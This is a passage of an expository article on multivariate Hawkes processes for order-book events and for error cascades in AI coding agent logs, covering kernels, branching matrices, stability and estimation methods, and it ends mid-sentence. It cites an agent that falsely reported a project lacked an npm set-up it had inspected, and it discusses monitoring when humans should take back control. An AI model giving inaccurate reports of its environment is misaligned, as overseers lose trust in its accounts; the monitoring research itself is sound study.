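# Multivariate Hawkes Processes in Order-Book Trading and in the Monitoring of AI Agent Actions

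## What is a multivariate Hawkes process?

A Hawkes process is a statistical model of events in time in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. The usual example is an earthquake and its aftershocks. The multivariate version has several types of event, and each type can raise the rate of the others as well as its own. Alan Hawkes proposed the model in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971) for epidemics, firing neurons and failing computers. Few people used it at first, but seismologists took it up in the late 1970s. Finance came later, and by the time of *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015), the model had become very popular for data that record every trade and quote. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field. More recently, Yan, Roze and colleagues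 (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, fitted Hawkes models to the errors of AI coding agents.

### Two event streams

A multivariate Hawkes process models an event stream, which is a list of events that each have a time and a type. *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* (2017) prints a short example, six messages that the Helsinki stock exchange logged in June 2010.

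| Milliseconds after first message | Order number | Event | Side | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6505727 | Cancellation | Sell | 126200 | 400 |
| 37 | 6505741 | Submission | Sell | 126500 | 300 |
| 37 | 6505741 | Cancellation | Sell | 126500 | 300 |
| 126 | 6511439 | Execution | Buy | 126100 | 17 |
| 126 | 6511439 | Submission | Buy | 126100 | 17 |
| 157 | 6511469 | Cancellation | Sell | 126600 | 300 |

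Some of the links between these messages can be identified without statistics. Order 6505741 was submitted and cancelled within the same millisecond, and those two messages must be linked because an order has to exist before it can be cancelled. It is harder to tell whether the top two lines are linked. A trader withdrew an offer to sell 400 shares, and 37 milliseconds later someone offered 300 at a slightly higher price. One trader may have been moving an offer, a second trader's program may have reacted to the withdrawal, or the two messages may be unrelated.

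The other stream comes from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software. Yan and colleagues found it in the public record of an agent's work on the Azure SDK for Java, a Microsoft code library. The agent's search had shown where a script was, but the agent then tried to read it from the wrong path and failed. Later it reported that the project lacked an authenticated set-up for npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, although it had inspected source code that contained that set-up. Yan and colleagues label the failed read an action error and the false report a state error, meaning a wrong claim about the project or its environment. The failed read may have helped cause the false report, since the results of earlier steps normally stay in the text the model works from. Or the repository may simply have been confusing, and the agent would have made the second mistake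 anyway.

Nobody can settle either case from one pair of events. A Hawkes process fitted to thousands of events estimates how much, on average, the rate of one type rises after an event of another type, and how long the rise lasts.

### Order books and action logs

The Helsinki messages are changes to a limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell one asset. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) gives the standard terms. Buy offers are on the bid side and sell offers are on the ask side. Each side is sorted from best price to worst, and offers at the same price queue in order of arrival. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest waiting sell price is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and their average is the mid-price. The depth at a price is the volume waiting there. Traders change the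 book in three ways. A limit order sets a price and can wait in the queue until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once against the best offers on the other side. A cancellation withdraws a limit order. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) explains that patient traders tend to use limit orders and impatient traders tend to use market orders.

Market orders are rare, making up only 1.7 to 3.3 percent of events in five heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 2015, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). Limit orders made up 52 or 53 percent, and cancellations, in which traders withdraw their offers, made up the rest, close to half. The modeller chooses how finely to divide these events into types. *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) describes a scheme with eight types: market orders, cancellations, limit orders inside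 the spread and limit orders elsewhere, each on the bid side and on the ask side. Separating the two kinds of limit order is useful because only those inside the spread change the best price.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are commands that let it read a file, edit it or run a program. In the loop that *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes, a user makes a request, and the model reads everything so far and either answers or calls one or more tools. Software runs the tools and appends their results to the text, which the model then reads, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. In the sessions collected for *TraceLab*, one request took 10.8 tool calls on average. Two common coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by default record each session with a time stamp on every user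 message, tool call, tool result and piece of model output. This record is the action log. The Azure example comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone still has to decide which log entries are mistakes, and an entry labeled as an error or an unwanted action is called an incident.

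### Events without memory

The Poisson process is the standard model of events that do not trigger one another, which makes it a baseline for detecting triggering. It has a constant rate of λ events per second and no memory, so the chance of an event in a short interval of h seconds is about λh whether the last event came a moment ago or an hour ago. The gaps between events are therefore independent of one another and exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1/λ seconds. Short gaps are more common than long ones under this distribution, which is why random events often look clumped even when nothing triggers them. The model also implies that the number of events in a window of fixed length has a variance equal to its mean.

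Clustered events break these rules. In a Poisson process with a constant rate of ten events a minute, about 96 minutes out of a hundred contain between four and sixteen events. A stream that is silent for three minutes and produces forty events in the fourth has the same average, but it is not such a process. The Helsinki messages are also clustered, though there are only a few of them. Their five gaps total 157 milliseconds, which gives a rate of about 32 per second. At that rate, only about three gaps in a hundred should be shorter than a millisecond, but two of the five are. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) calls the basic Poisson process "highly inappropriate" for orders in a stock because traders follow one another.

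Events can cluster without triggering one another. The rate of a Poisson process can vary with the time of day, high when the exchange opens and low around lunch, so events bunch together even though none affects another. Poisson and Hawkes processes differ in what determines their intensity, which is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, given everything that has happened so far. The intensity of a Hawkes process depends on all earlier events, while that of a Poisson process can depend on the time of day but not on earlier events.

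### The intensity for one type of event

For a single type of event the Hawkes intensity at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s),

where the sum runs over the times s of all events before t. The number μ is the baseline rate, the part of the intensity that does not depend on earlier events. The function φ is the kernel. Its argument is the time since an event, and its value is the amount which that event still adds to the intensity. In the original model the kernel is never negative, and contributions from different events simply add up.

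Most applications use an exponential kernel, φ(t) = αe^(−βt). Each event immediately raises the intensity by α, and this increase then decays at rate β. Laub and colleagues simulate a process with μ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 2 in the 2024 review. With time in seconds, the intensity after a long silence is 0.5 events per second. An event raises it to 1.5. Half a second later it has fallen to about 0.87, and another event at that moment would raise it to about 1.87. If no more events follow, it is back within 0.01 of the baseline three seconds later. The exponential kernel is popular in large part because a computer can track the intensity with one running total, adding α at each event and letting the total decay in between, without going back over past events.

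The main alternative is a power law, φ(t) = K/(c + t)^p with p above 1, which comes from a nineteenth-century law for the rate of aftershocks. It eventually fades much more slowly than the exponential. With K = 0.25, c = 0.5 and p = 2, it starts at the same height as the exponential kernel above and has the same area under it. But five seconds after an event, the power law adds about 0.008 to the intensity, some 180 times as much as the exponential. Of all the events that one event triggers, one in eleven comes more than five seconds later under the power law, compared with about one in 22,000 under the exponential. Choosing the wrong shape can therefore lead a modeller to badly misjudge how long influence lasts. In markets, something close to a power law usually fits the data better.

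### The intensity for several types

With several types, every type i has its own intensity, and events of every type can contribute to it:

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j Σ_s φ_ij(t − s).

Here μ_i is the baseline rate of type i. The outer sum runs over all types j, including i itself, and the inner sum over the times s of past events of type j. The kernel φ_ij is the amount a type-j event adds to the rate of type i, as a function of the time since the event. In φ_ij the affected type comes first and the source second, as in Bacry and colleagues; the 2024 review by Laub and colleagues uses the reverse order.

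Let type 1 be market orders and type 2 limit orders. Then φ_11 describes self-excitation among market orders, where each order raises the rate of later ones, and φ_22 does the same for limit orders. The other two kernels describe cross-excitation. φ_21 is the effect of a market order on the rate of limit orders, and φ_12 is the effect of a limit order on the rate of market orders. These two can differ in size and shape, and either can be zero. The number of kernels is the square of the number of event types, so the scheme with eight types of order-book event has 64.

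Yan and colleagues use the same formula for an agent's mistakes, with S for state errors and A for action errors. In the Azure example, the kernel of interest would be φ_SA, the rise in the rate of state errors after an action error. They add a factor, absent from the market version, that shrinks the kernels when a human checks the agent's work more carefully. They present the model as a reduced-form description, meaning that it describes how the predicted rate of errors varies with past errors, without describing what happens inside the agent.

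The formula is restrictive in two ways. First, the baseline μ_i is constant, while real activity varies with the time of day. The usual remedy is to let μ_i vary with the time of day too. Second, the kernels are never negative, so an event can raise the rate of later events but never lower it. The formula therefore cannot represent a trade that calms the market or a human correction that makes an agent more careful. A nonlinear version of the model allows negative kernels by passing the whole sum through a function that keeps the intensity above zero. Bacry and colleagues report finding such kernels in financial data. Most of the simple formulas below do not hold for the nonlinear version.

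### Spontaneous events and their descendants

A second description of the same process is often easier to think with. In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes proved, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, that every stationary self-exciting process with finite intensity consists of families of events. Stationary means that the statistics of the process do not drift over time. One can build such a process as follows.

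1. For each type i, spontaneous events arrive as a Poisson process with rate μ_i. The literature calls them immigrants.
2. Every event of type j produces children of type i, for each i, at a rate of φ_ij(u) when its own age is u. It does so independently of all other events.
3. The children produce children by the same rule, and so on until the families die out.
4. Put all the events on one time line and throw away the record of who descended from whom.

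The family picture gives the Hawkes process above because the intensity is a sum. Each term can be treated as the rate of a separate Poisson stream, one for the spontaneous events and one for each past event, and independent Poisson streams combine into a stream whose rate is the sum of theirs. The family picture fails for the nonlinear version because its intensity is no longer a plain sum.

Real data don't record parents. An exchange's message list, for example, gives each event's time and type but not which earlier event, if any, triggered it. Given the model, one can still calculate the probability that one event is the parent of another. In the earlier example with the exponential kernel, if an event occurs half a second after another and nothing else has happened recently, the intensity just before it is 0.5 from the baseline plus 0.37 from the earlier event. The new event is therefore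 spontaneous with probability 0.5/0.87, or about 58 percent, and a child of the earlier one with probability 42 percent. Seismologists use this kind of calculation to sort background earthquakes from aftershocks. For a single pair of events, such as the first two lines from Helsinki, the model can give only a probability of this kind.

### The branching matrix and stability

How many children does an event have? In the family picture a type-j event produces type-i children at rate φ_ij(u), so over its whole life it produces on average

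G_ij = the area under φ_ij from zero to infinity.

The table G of these averages is the branching matrix. *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* (2016) stresses that the entries of G count only direct children, not events triggered through an intermediate event.

With one type of event, G is a single number n, the branching ratio. For the exponential kernel, n is α/β, which is 0.5 in the example. An event has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren, and so on. If n is below 1, these numbers add up to n/(1 − n) descendants. A family therefore has 1/(1 − n) members on average, including the spontaneous event that starts it. Since an average of μ families start per second, the mean rate is μ/(1 − n). In the example, this is one event per second, twice the baseline. The 2015 tutorial by Laub and colleagues notes that n is also the share of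 all events that are triggered by earlier events, which would be nine in ten for a stream with n = 0.9.

At n = 1 the sum has no finite value. Bacry and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Below 1, every family dies out after a limited number of generations. At exactly 1, every family still dies out, but family sizes vary so much that their average is infinite. Above 1, some families never end, and the average intensity grows exponentially. Even when the branching ratio is far below 1, it strongly affects how uneven the stream is. A limit theorem in the 2015 tutorial implies that, over long windows, the variance of the event count is 1/(1 − n)² times its mean. This factor is 1 for a Poisson process, 4 for n = 0.5, and 100 for n = 0.9.

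Several types work the same way, with a matrix in place of the number. The average children of one type-j event are column j of G, the average grandchildren column j of G², and so on. All the generations together, including the original event, are

I + G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum converges exactly when the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which an average family shrinks or grows from one generation to the next, once the mix of types within a generation has settled down. It takes over the role of n, and it is what "branching ratio" means for a process with several types.

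The process is stable if the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1, which depends on all the entries together. Suppose there are two event types, A and B, and neither type triggers itself. Each A triggers two B events on average, and each B triggers 0.4 A events. Each A then leads, through B, to an average of 0.8 further A events. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, so the process is stable even though one entry is 2. Now suppose that each event triggers an average of 0.5 events of its own type and 0.6 of the other. All the entries are below 1, but the largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so the process explodes.

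The mean rates come from simple bookkeeping. Write Λ_i for the long-run average rate of type i. Spontaneous events contribute μ_i to it. Events of type j arrive at rate Λ_j and have G_ij children of type i each, so they contribute G_ij Λ_j. Hence Λ_i = μ_i + Σ_j G_ij Λ_j, or in matrix form Λ = μ + GΛ, and the solution is

Λ = (I − G)⁻¹ μ.

Hawkes had this formula by 1971. It depends only on the areas under the kernels, so two processes can have the same mean rates and the same branching matrix even if influence lasts milliseconds in one and hours in the other.

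### A worked example

Take market orders as type 1 and limit orders as type 2. Let the baseline rates be 1 and 2 per second, and let the branching matrix be

G = [[0.5, 0.1], [0.4, 0.3]].

The numbers are invented, and market orders are far more common in this example than on Nasdaq. In the first column, each market order directly triggers an average of 0.5 further market orders and 0.4 limit orders. In the second, each limit order directly triggers an average of 0.1 market orders and 0.3 further limit orders.

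The eigenvalues x of G solve x² − 0.8x + 0.11 = 0, and they are about 0.62 and 0.18. The larger is below 1, so the process is stable. Inverting I − G gives

(I − G)⁻¹ ≈ [[2.26, 0.32], [1.29, 1.61]],

and multiplying this by the baseline rates gives mean rates of about 2.90 market orders and 4.52 limit orders per second. The columns of the inverse are family sizes. A spontaneous market order heads a family of about 2.26 market orders and 1.29 limit orders, itself included, which makes about 3.5 events in all. A spontaneous limit order heads a family of only 1.9.

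The 3.5 is the sum of all generations, counting the original market order as 1. That order has on average 0.9 children, 0.61 grandchildren, 0.39 great-grandchildren and 0.24 descendants in the generation after that. The ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's is 0.68, then 0.64, then 0.63, and it settles at the eigenvalue of 0.62.

One can also split each mean rate by the immediate origin of the orders, in events per second:

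| | Spontaneous | Children of market orders | Children of limit orders | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market orders | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 2.90 |
| Limit orders | 2.00 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 4.52 |

(The missing 0.01 in the lower row is due to rounding.) Of the 7.42 events per second, 3 are spontaneous, so about 60 percent are triggered by earlier events. This share is close to the largest eigenvalue but not equal to it. The branching ratio exactly equals the share of triggered events only when there is one event type. With several types, the share also depends on the baseline rates.

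Small changes in G have a large effect on the mean rates when its largest eigenvalue is close to 1. Raising the self-excitation of market orders from 0.5 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.62 to 0.96. The mean rate of market orders rises from 2.90 to 30 per second and that of limit orders from 4.52 to 20, although there are still three spontaneous events per second. The process becomes unstable when the self-excitation reaches about 0.94. This threshold would be 1 for market orders alone, but it is lower here because some of the limit orders they trigger go on to trigger more market orders.

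### What "triggers" means

In a Hawkes process, the words "trigger", "child" and "excite" describe prediction, although they sound causal. If φ_21 is positive, someone who knows the times of recent market orders as well as recent limit orders can forecast limit orders better than someone who knows only about the limit orders. Economists call this Granger causality. *Causal Discovery in Hawkes Processes by Minimum Description Length* (2022) cites a proof by Eichler, Dahlhaus and Dueck that type j does not Granger-cause type i if and only if φ_ij is zero. *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* also uses Granger's definition, on the grounds that the question of real causality is too complex in general.

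The match also depends on which event types the model includes. Suppose a news item makes some traders send market orders within a millisecond and slower traders send limit orders a tenth of a second later. Because the market orders predict the limit orders very well, a model without the news will show a strong φ_21, even though cancelling the market orders would not have stopped any limit orders. Similarly, a slow server can make an agent's tool calls fail one after another in the log, although no failure caused the next. *Causal screening for dynamical systems* (2019) warns that treating a partially observed system as fully observed may lead to false conclusions of this kind, and *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) attempts to recover the structure when some of the processes are hidden.

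Hawkes noticed a version of the problem in the original paper, which compares the self-exciting process with a doubly stochastic one, where the rate varies at random for outside reasons and events have no effect on each other. For a suitable choice of the varying rate, the two have identical means and covariances, so no method that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. Methods that use the exact time of every event have more information, but even they cannot always distinguish clustering from a randomly varying rate. Hawkes cites a clustering process and a doubly stochastic process, both due to the statistician Maurice Bartlett, that are identical in every statistical respect.

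Hawkes notes that if a second event stream excites the first, and both are observed, the covariance between them distinguishes this case from self-excitation. Intervening helps more than observing, because someone who sends orders to an exchange, or plants errors in an agent's working text, at random times knows that no hidden driver determined those times.

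## How are the kernels estimated when their shape is unknown?

The analyst has to estimate the baseline rates and kernels from the times and types of events alone. Parametric methods assume a formula for the kernels, such as the exponential, and search for the few parameter values that fit best. Nonparametric methods leave the shape open and estimate the height of each kernel at many separate delays. The parametric approach needs less data, and its measure of fit, the likelihood, is also useful for judging the other methods.

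### The likelihood

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values under which the observed stream would have been most probable. For a stream observed from time 0 to time T, the log likelihood is

log L = Σ_k log λ_{i_k}(t_k) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ λ_i(t) dt,

where event k has time t_k and type i_k. The first sum is large when the intensity was high at the moments when events happened. The second is the total number of events that the model predicts, so it penalises a high intensity everywhere else. It comes from the gaps, because the probability that nothing happens during a gap is e to the power of minus the total intensity over it. For a Poisson process with N events the formula reduces to N log λ − λT, which is largest when λ = N/T, the observed rate.

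A model with more parameters can always do at least as well on the data it was fitted to. It is fairer to fit the models on one part of the data and compare their log likelihoods on a held-out part. Log likelihood is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat means that the held-out data are e (about 2.7) times as probable under the better model.

No formula gives the best parameters of a Hawkes process directly. A computer has to try many values, and each try requires the intensity at every event. Summing over all past events each time would take about 500 billion terms for a stream of a million events. With an exponential kernel, the running total described earlier avoids this. Let E_k be that total, the excitation left over just before event k. Then E_1 = 0 and

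E_k = e^(−β(t_k − t_{k−1})) (E_{k−1} + α).

In the earlier example, μ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 2, with events at 0, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The excitation just before the second event is e^(−1) × 1 = 0.37. Just before the third it is e^(−2) × 1.37 = 0.19, so the intensity there is 0.69. The recursion needs one step per event, so a million events take a million steps instead of 500 billion terms. It can also run in real time, since a program only has to store the total and the time of the last update. With several event types, the program stores one total per type, and an event of type j adds α_ij to the total of each type i.

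Each step of the recursion needs the result of the one before, which long kept people from splitting the work across many processors. Raza and Smith (2026) solved this problem in *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes*. Each step multiplies the old total by one number and adds another, so two consecutive steps can be combined into a single step of the same form with new numbers. A graphics processor can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, to compute the exact likelihood apart from rounding. One pass over 32.7 million posts from 2,494 websites took 48 seconds, so a fit of 1,000 passes would take about 13 hours. On simulated data, the direct sum over past events failed before reaching 100,000 events. The gain is small for short streams, or on machines with neither a graphics processor nor many ordinary cores.

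Faster computing doesn't reduce the amount of data a fit needs. Raza and Smith also simulated streams of a million events each and varied the number of event types. With 250 types, there were 16 events per entry of the branching matrix, and the error in the estimated matrix was 4 percent. The error was 10 percent with 500 types and four events per entry, and 63 percent with 1,000 types and one event per entry.

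### When the assumed shape is wrong

An exponential kernel always peaks at the moment of the event, so if traders need a tenth of a second to react, no choice of α and β can reproduce that delay.

Assuming the wrong kernel shape can also distort the estimated size of a kernel. *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* describes a simulation with 100 event types in three blocks, where the kernels of one block decayed ten times as fast as those of the next. The researchers fitted exponential kernels with one common decay rate, set to the true value for one block. The fit recovered that block well but overestimated the entries of the branching matrix in the other two.

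A long tail causes a different error. If some children arrive minutes after their parents but the fitted kernel decays to zero within seconds, the fit attributes those children to the baseline, so it overestimates μ and underestimates the branching ratio. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, warn that any likelihood estimate of the branching ratio depends heavily on the assumed kernel. They recommend checking the estimate with a method that assumes no particular shape.

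A common compromise is to sum several exponentials with different decay rates. The recursion still works, with one running total per rate, and a handful of rates can approximate a power law over a limited range. But if all the weights are positive, as they usually are, the sum can only fall with time, so it can't represent delays or inhibition.

### Expectation-maximisation

If the data included each event's parent, a kernel could be estimated by counting how many children arrive at each delay. When the parents are unknown, expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a rough guess at the kernel, uses it to calculate probabilities for the parents, and uses those probabilities to get a better estimate of the kernel. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

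1. Start with any positive guess for the baseline and the kernel.
2. For each event, divide the parentage in proportion to the contributions to the intensity. If the baseline contributes 0.5 and two past events contribute 0.3 and 0.2, the event is spontaneous with probability 0.5, a child of the first with probability 0.3 and a child of the second with probability 0.2.
3. Add up the probabilities of being spontaneous over all events and divide by the length of the recording. This is the new baseline.
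4. Sort the other probabilities by the delay between parent and child. For each range of delays, divide their sum by the number of possible parents and by the width of the range. This is the new kernel.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are 1,000 events, and the probabilities that each event's parent came at most 0.1 seconds earlier add up to 60. The updated kernel at those delays is 60/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.6 per second, which adds 0.06 children per event to the branching ratio. Edge effects aside, no round of EM lowers the likelihood, so EM can be used to maximise it without assuming a shape for the kernel. With several event types, the analyst adds up the probabilities separately for each pair of parent type and child type.

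EM slows down when each event has many plausible parents. Bacry and Muzy (2014), in *Second order statistics characterization of Hawkes processes and non-parametric estimation*, compared its running time with that of their own method. The two methods took about equally long when only the length of the stream increased. Bacry and Muzy then kept the number of events at 100,000 and raised the baseline as much as 128-fold, so that more events fell within reach of the kernel. The more they raised it, the slower EM became relative to their method. Slowly fading kernels have the same effect, which is a drawback for market data.

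EM also cannot show inhibition, because the probability that one event triggered another cannot be negative. Bacry and Muzy simulated about 100,000 events from a kernel that was negative at short delays and positive at longer ones, and EM recovered only the positive part.

### Solving for the kernels from average activity

Bacry and Muzy's method starts from an easily measured quantity, g_ij(t), which is the excess rate of type-i events t seconds after a type-j event. To compute it, one counts the type-i events that occurred around t seconds after each type-j event, converts the average count to a rate, and subtracts the long-run rate of type i.

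The excess differs from the kernel because it also includes indirect effects. In the exponential example, the kernel is e^(−2t), with an area of 0.5. The excess is 1.5e^(−t), which starts 50% higher, decays half as fast, and has an area of 1.5. An average event is therefore followed by 1.5 more events than usual. Of these, 0.5 are its children, 0.5 are grandchildren and later descendants, and 0.5 are siblings, cousins and other relatives that share an ancestor with it. Treating the excess as the kernel would overstate direct influence by a factor of three.

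The Wiener-Hopf equations separate the direct part from the rest. For all t > 0,

g_ij(t) = φ_ij(t) + Σ_k ∫₀^∞ φ_ik(s) g_kj(t − s) ds.

The excess rate of type i at time t after a type-j event is the direct effect of that event plus the effects of other events that tend to occur around it. Type-k events s seconds before t have an excess rate of g_kj(t − s), and each adds φ_ik(s) to the rate of type i at t. When s is larger than t, these type-k events come before the type-j event, and their contribution accounts for the shared ancestors. The excess at these negative times can also be estimated from the data, because the pairs in which type k precedes type j are the same pairs in which type j follows type k.

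Hawkes had used this equation to calculate the excess from known kernels. Bacry and Muzy proved that the excess determines the kernels uniquely, so one can instead solve for the kernels. To do this, one first estimates g on a grid of delays, averaging over a small interval called the bandwidth. Replacing the integral with a weighted sum over Q points in time then turns the equation into a system of linear equations. With eight event types and 30 points, there are 240 unknowns for each affected type. Finally, one calculates the area under each kernel. These areas form the branching matrix G, and the baseline rates follow from the measured mean rates as μ = (I − G)Λ.

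In Bacry and Muzy's simulations, 20 to 40 points were enough for samples of 10,000 to 10 million events. The bandwidth matters more than the number of points. A bandwidth that is too wide blurs the kernel, and one that is too narrow leaves too few events in each average. Bacry and Muzy choose it by cross-validation, estimating on part of the data and checking against the rest. Under their simplest smoothing scheme, even with the best bandwidth, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of events, so halving the error takes eight times the data.

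The method works well when there is enough data. One simulation had three event types arranged in a loop, each exciting one of the others after a delay, with about 100,000 events of each type. The method recovered all three delayed kernels and gave estimates near zero for the six that did not exist. It also recovered the partly negative kernel that EM had failed to recover. This works as long as inhibition rarely pushes the intensity down to zero, because the process stops being linear there and the equations fail. Bacry and Muzy concede that other methods suit small samples better, since the equations may not remain well behaved when the measured averages are very noisy.

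### Slowly decaying kernels

Order-book kernels range from about 100 microseconds to 100 seconds. The standard version of the method spaces its points almost evenly, so it would need around a million points to capture the fast part of the kernel. Bacry, Jaisson and Muzy (2014), in *Estimation of slowly decreasing Hawkes kernels*, looked for a better way to space the points.

The obvious remedy, spacing the points evenly on a logarithmic scale, underestimated the kernel's area in a test on simulated data. Such a grid has as many points between one and ten milliseconds as between one and ten seconds. The test used the power-law kernel 0.06/(0.005 + t)^1.3, which has an area of 0.98, and the estimate was 0.85. This error matters because a family has 50 members on average when the branching ratio is 0.98 and fewer than seven when it is 0.85. The error came from the term g(t − s), which changes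 fastest where s is close to t. For a large t, the logarithmic grid has few points there.

To solve this, they kept a logarithmic grid for the kernel but treated the kernel as a straight line between neighbouring grid points. This leaves only integrals of g, which one can compute beforehand from the data on a much finer grid. With 200 points, the estimated kernel matched the true one from milliseconds to beyond a thousand seconds. However, this test used a very long simulation of ten million seconds, or some 25 million events at the process's mean rate.

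Bacry and colleagues also explain that the equations still have exactly one solution when the data do not come from a Hawkes process. That solution is the linear predictor of the intensity with the least mean-square error. A fitted kernel can therefore be a useful summary of a stream that breaks the model's assumptions, although the events can no longer be described as parents and children.

### Counting events in bins

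Kirchner (2017), in *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process*, reaches a similar result with more familiar tools. Cut the time line into short bins of width Δ and count the events in each. If X_n is the count in bin n, then for one event type

X_n ≈ Δμ + Σ_k Δφ(kΔ) X_{n−k} + noise,

where k runs from 1 to some largest number of bins p. This is an autoregression, a linear regression of each count on the counts before it. With several types it becomes a vector autoregression, in which the recent counts of all types predict the next count of each. Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients, and dividing them by Δ gives the heights of the kernels. Suppose the bins are 0.1 seconds wide and each market order adds 0.05 to the expected number of limit orders three bins later. Then the kernel from market orders to limit orders is about 0.5 per second at a delay of 0.3 seconds.

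The approximation introduces three errors. Events in the same bin cannot trigger one another, so the regression attributes them all to earlier bins or to the baseline. Any influence that lasts longer than p bins is lost, which makes the branching ratio too low. Finally, a sum over bins only approximates an integral. Narrower bins reduce the first and third errors, but the variance of each estimated kernel height grows in proportion to 1/Δ. The variance of the branching ratio hardly changes, because the noise averages out when the heights are added up. Kirchner therefore advises making the bins as small as computing power allows if the goal is to estimate the branching ratio. He chooses the longest delay using Akaike's criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of coefficients.

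A major advantage of the regression over the methods above is that it gives standard errors, so an analyst can tell whether a bump in a kernel is larger than chance would produce. Kirchner simulated a process with two event types 2,000 times, with about 5,000 events of each type per run. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in 94.5 percent of runs for a baseline rate and 94.8 percent for a point on a kernel. The regression can also detect inhibition because its coefficients can be negative, and Kirchner reports some inhibition at very short delays in order-book data.

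With eight event types and 100 bins of history, the regression has 6,408 coefficients. Poignard and Potiron (2026), in *Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares*, keep the regression but assume a kernel shape, and they treat only a single event type. Their kernel is a weighted sum of exponentials with fixed decay rates. The intensity is then linear in the baseline and the weights, so a kernel with three exponentials needs only four coefficients. The predictor for each exponential is a total of past counts that decays over time, and the usual recursion updates it. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples and derive a test for linear hypotheses about the coefficients.

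This method still relies on maximum likelihood when the decay rates are unknown, as they usually are. Poignard and Potiron take the rates from a maximum likelihood fit, then use Akaike's criterion to choose the bin width and the number of exponentials. On real trade times, the fitted model predicted the number of transactions out of sample slightly better than maximum likelihood did. They interpret three exponentials as three types of trader, but a sum of exponentials is also a standard way to approximate a single power law, so I think the number of exponentials is weak evidence for that interpretation.

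### Estimating only the branching matrix

Sometimes we only need to know how many events each event triggers, not when. With one event type, we can estimate this number from the mean and variance of the event count alone.

We count the events in many windows of length W, long enough that few families straddle an edge, so each count is approximately a sum of whole families. Let S be the size of a family, with mean 1/(1 − n). A family consists of its founder and the families headed by the founder's children, and the number of children is Poisson with mean n. The sum of a Poisson number of independent terms has a variance equal to the expected number of terms times the mean square of one term, so Var(S) = n E[S²]. Substituting this into E[S²] = Var(S) + 1/(1 − n)² gives E[S²] = 1/(1 − n)³.

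The number of families in a window is itself Poisson, with mean μW. By the same rule the count has variance μW/(1 − n)³, while its mean is μW/(1 − n). Dividing one by the other leaves

variance/mean = 1/(1 − n)², or n = 1 − √(mean/variance).

If windows contain 100 events on average with a variance of 2,500, the square root of the mean divided by the variance is 0.2, so the branching ratio n is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Hardiman and Bouchaud introduced this estimator and derived it from the correlation of the event rate with itself over time.

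The method has one setting, the length of the window. Short windows split families of events and make the estimate of the branching ratio n too low. For an exponential kernel with β = 1 and windows of 20 seconds, a true n of 0.75 is estimated at about 0.72 and one of 0.95 at about 0.92, even with unlimited data. Long windows leave too few counts for a reliable variance. There is usually a good length in between for an exponential kernel, but there may be none for a power-law kernel with n close to 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud found in simulations of that case that the estimate kept rising slowly as they lengthened the window.

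A more basic weakness is that the estimator attributes all extra variance to triggering. If the rate of a Poisson process varies so that half of the windows have an expected count of 50 and half 150, the mean count is 100 and the variance is 2,600. The formula then gives n = 0.80, although no event triggered any other. Analysts usually correct for the daily pattern of activity first, but they can't correct for rate changes they don't know about.

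For several event types, the variance becomes a covariance matrix and the relation becomes C = R L Rᵀ, where C contains the long-run covariances of the counts per unit of time, R is (I − G)⁻¹, and L is a diagonal matrix of the mean rates. C does not determine G because C is symmetric, so eight event types give only 36 different numbers for 64 unknowns. Covariances over long windows do not contain the order in which the events occurred.

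*Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* adds third-order cumulants, which measure how lopsided the joint distribution of the counts is. They supply the missing information because they depend on the direction of time. The algorithm searches for the matrix R whose predicted covariances and third-order cumulants come closest to the measured ones, then computes G as I − R⁻¹. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the result depends on the starting point. The analyst also has to choose how far before and after each event to count.

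In a simulation with ten event types and about 100,000 events of each, the cumulant method took 20 seconds. Four methods that estimate whole kernels took between 12 and 16 minutes, even though they ran on 56 processor cores. The cumulant method's average relative error was 0.001, against 0.005 for the Wiener-Hopf method, the most accurate of the four. With 100 event types, the cumulant method took 47 seconds, against 40 minutes or more for the three other methods that the researchers could still run. But it estimates only each kernel's total, which doesn't show whether influence lasts milliseconds or hours and so can't supply a live intensity. A kernel that is first negative and then equally positive would have a total of zero and look like no influence.

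### Testing the fit

All these methods return an answer even if a Hawkes process describes the data badly. The time-rescaling test checks for this. It replaces ordinary time by a clock that runs at the speed of the fitted intensity. For events of one type, the gap between two successive events on this clock is

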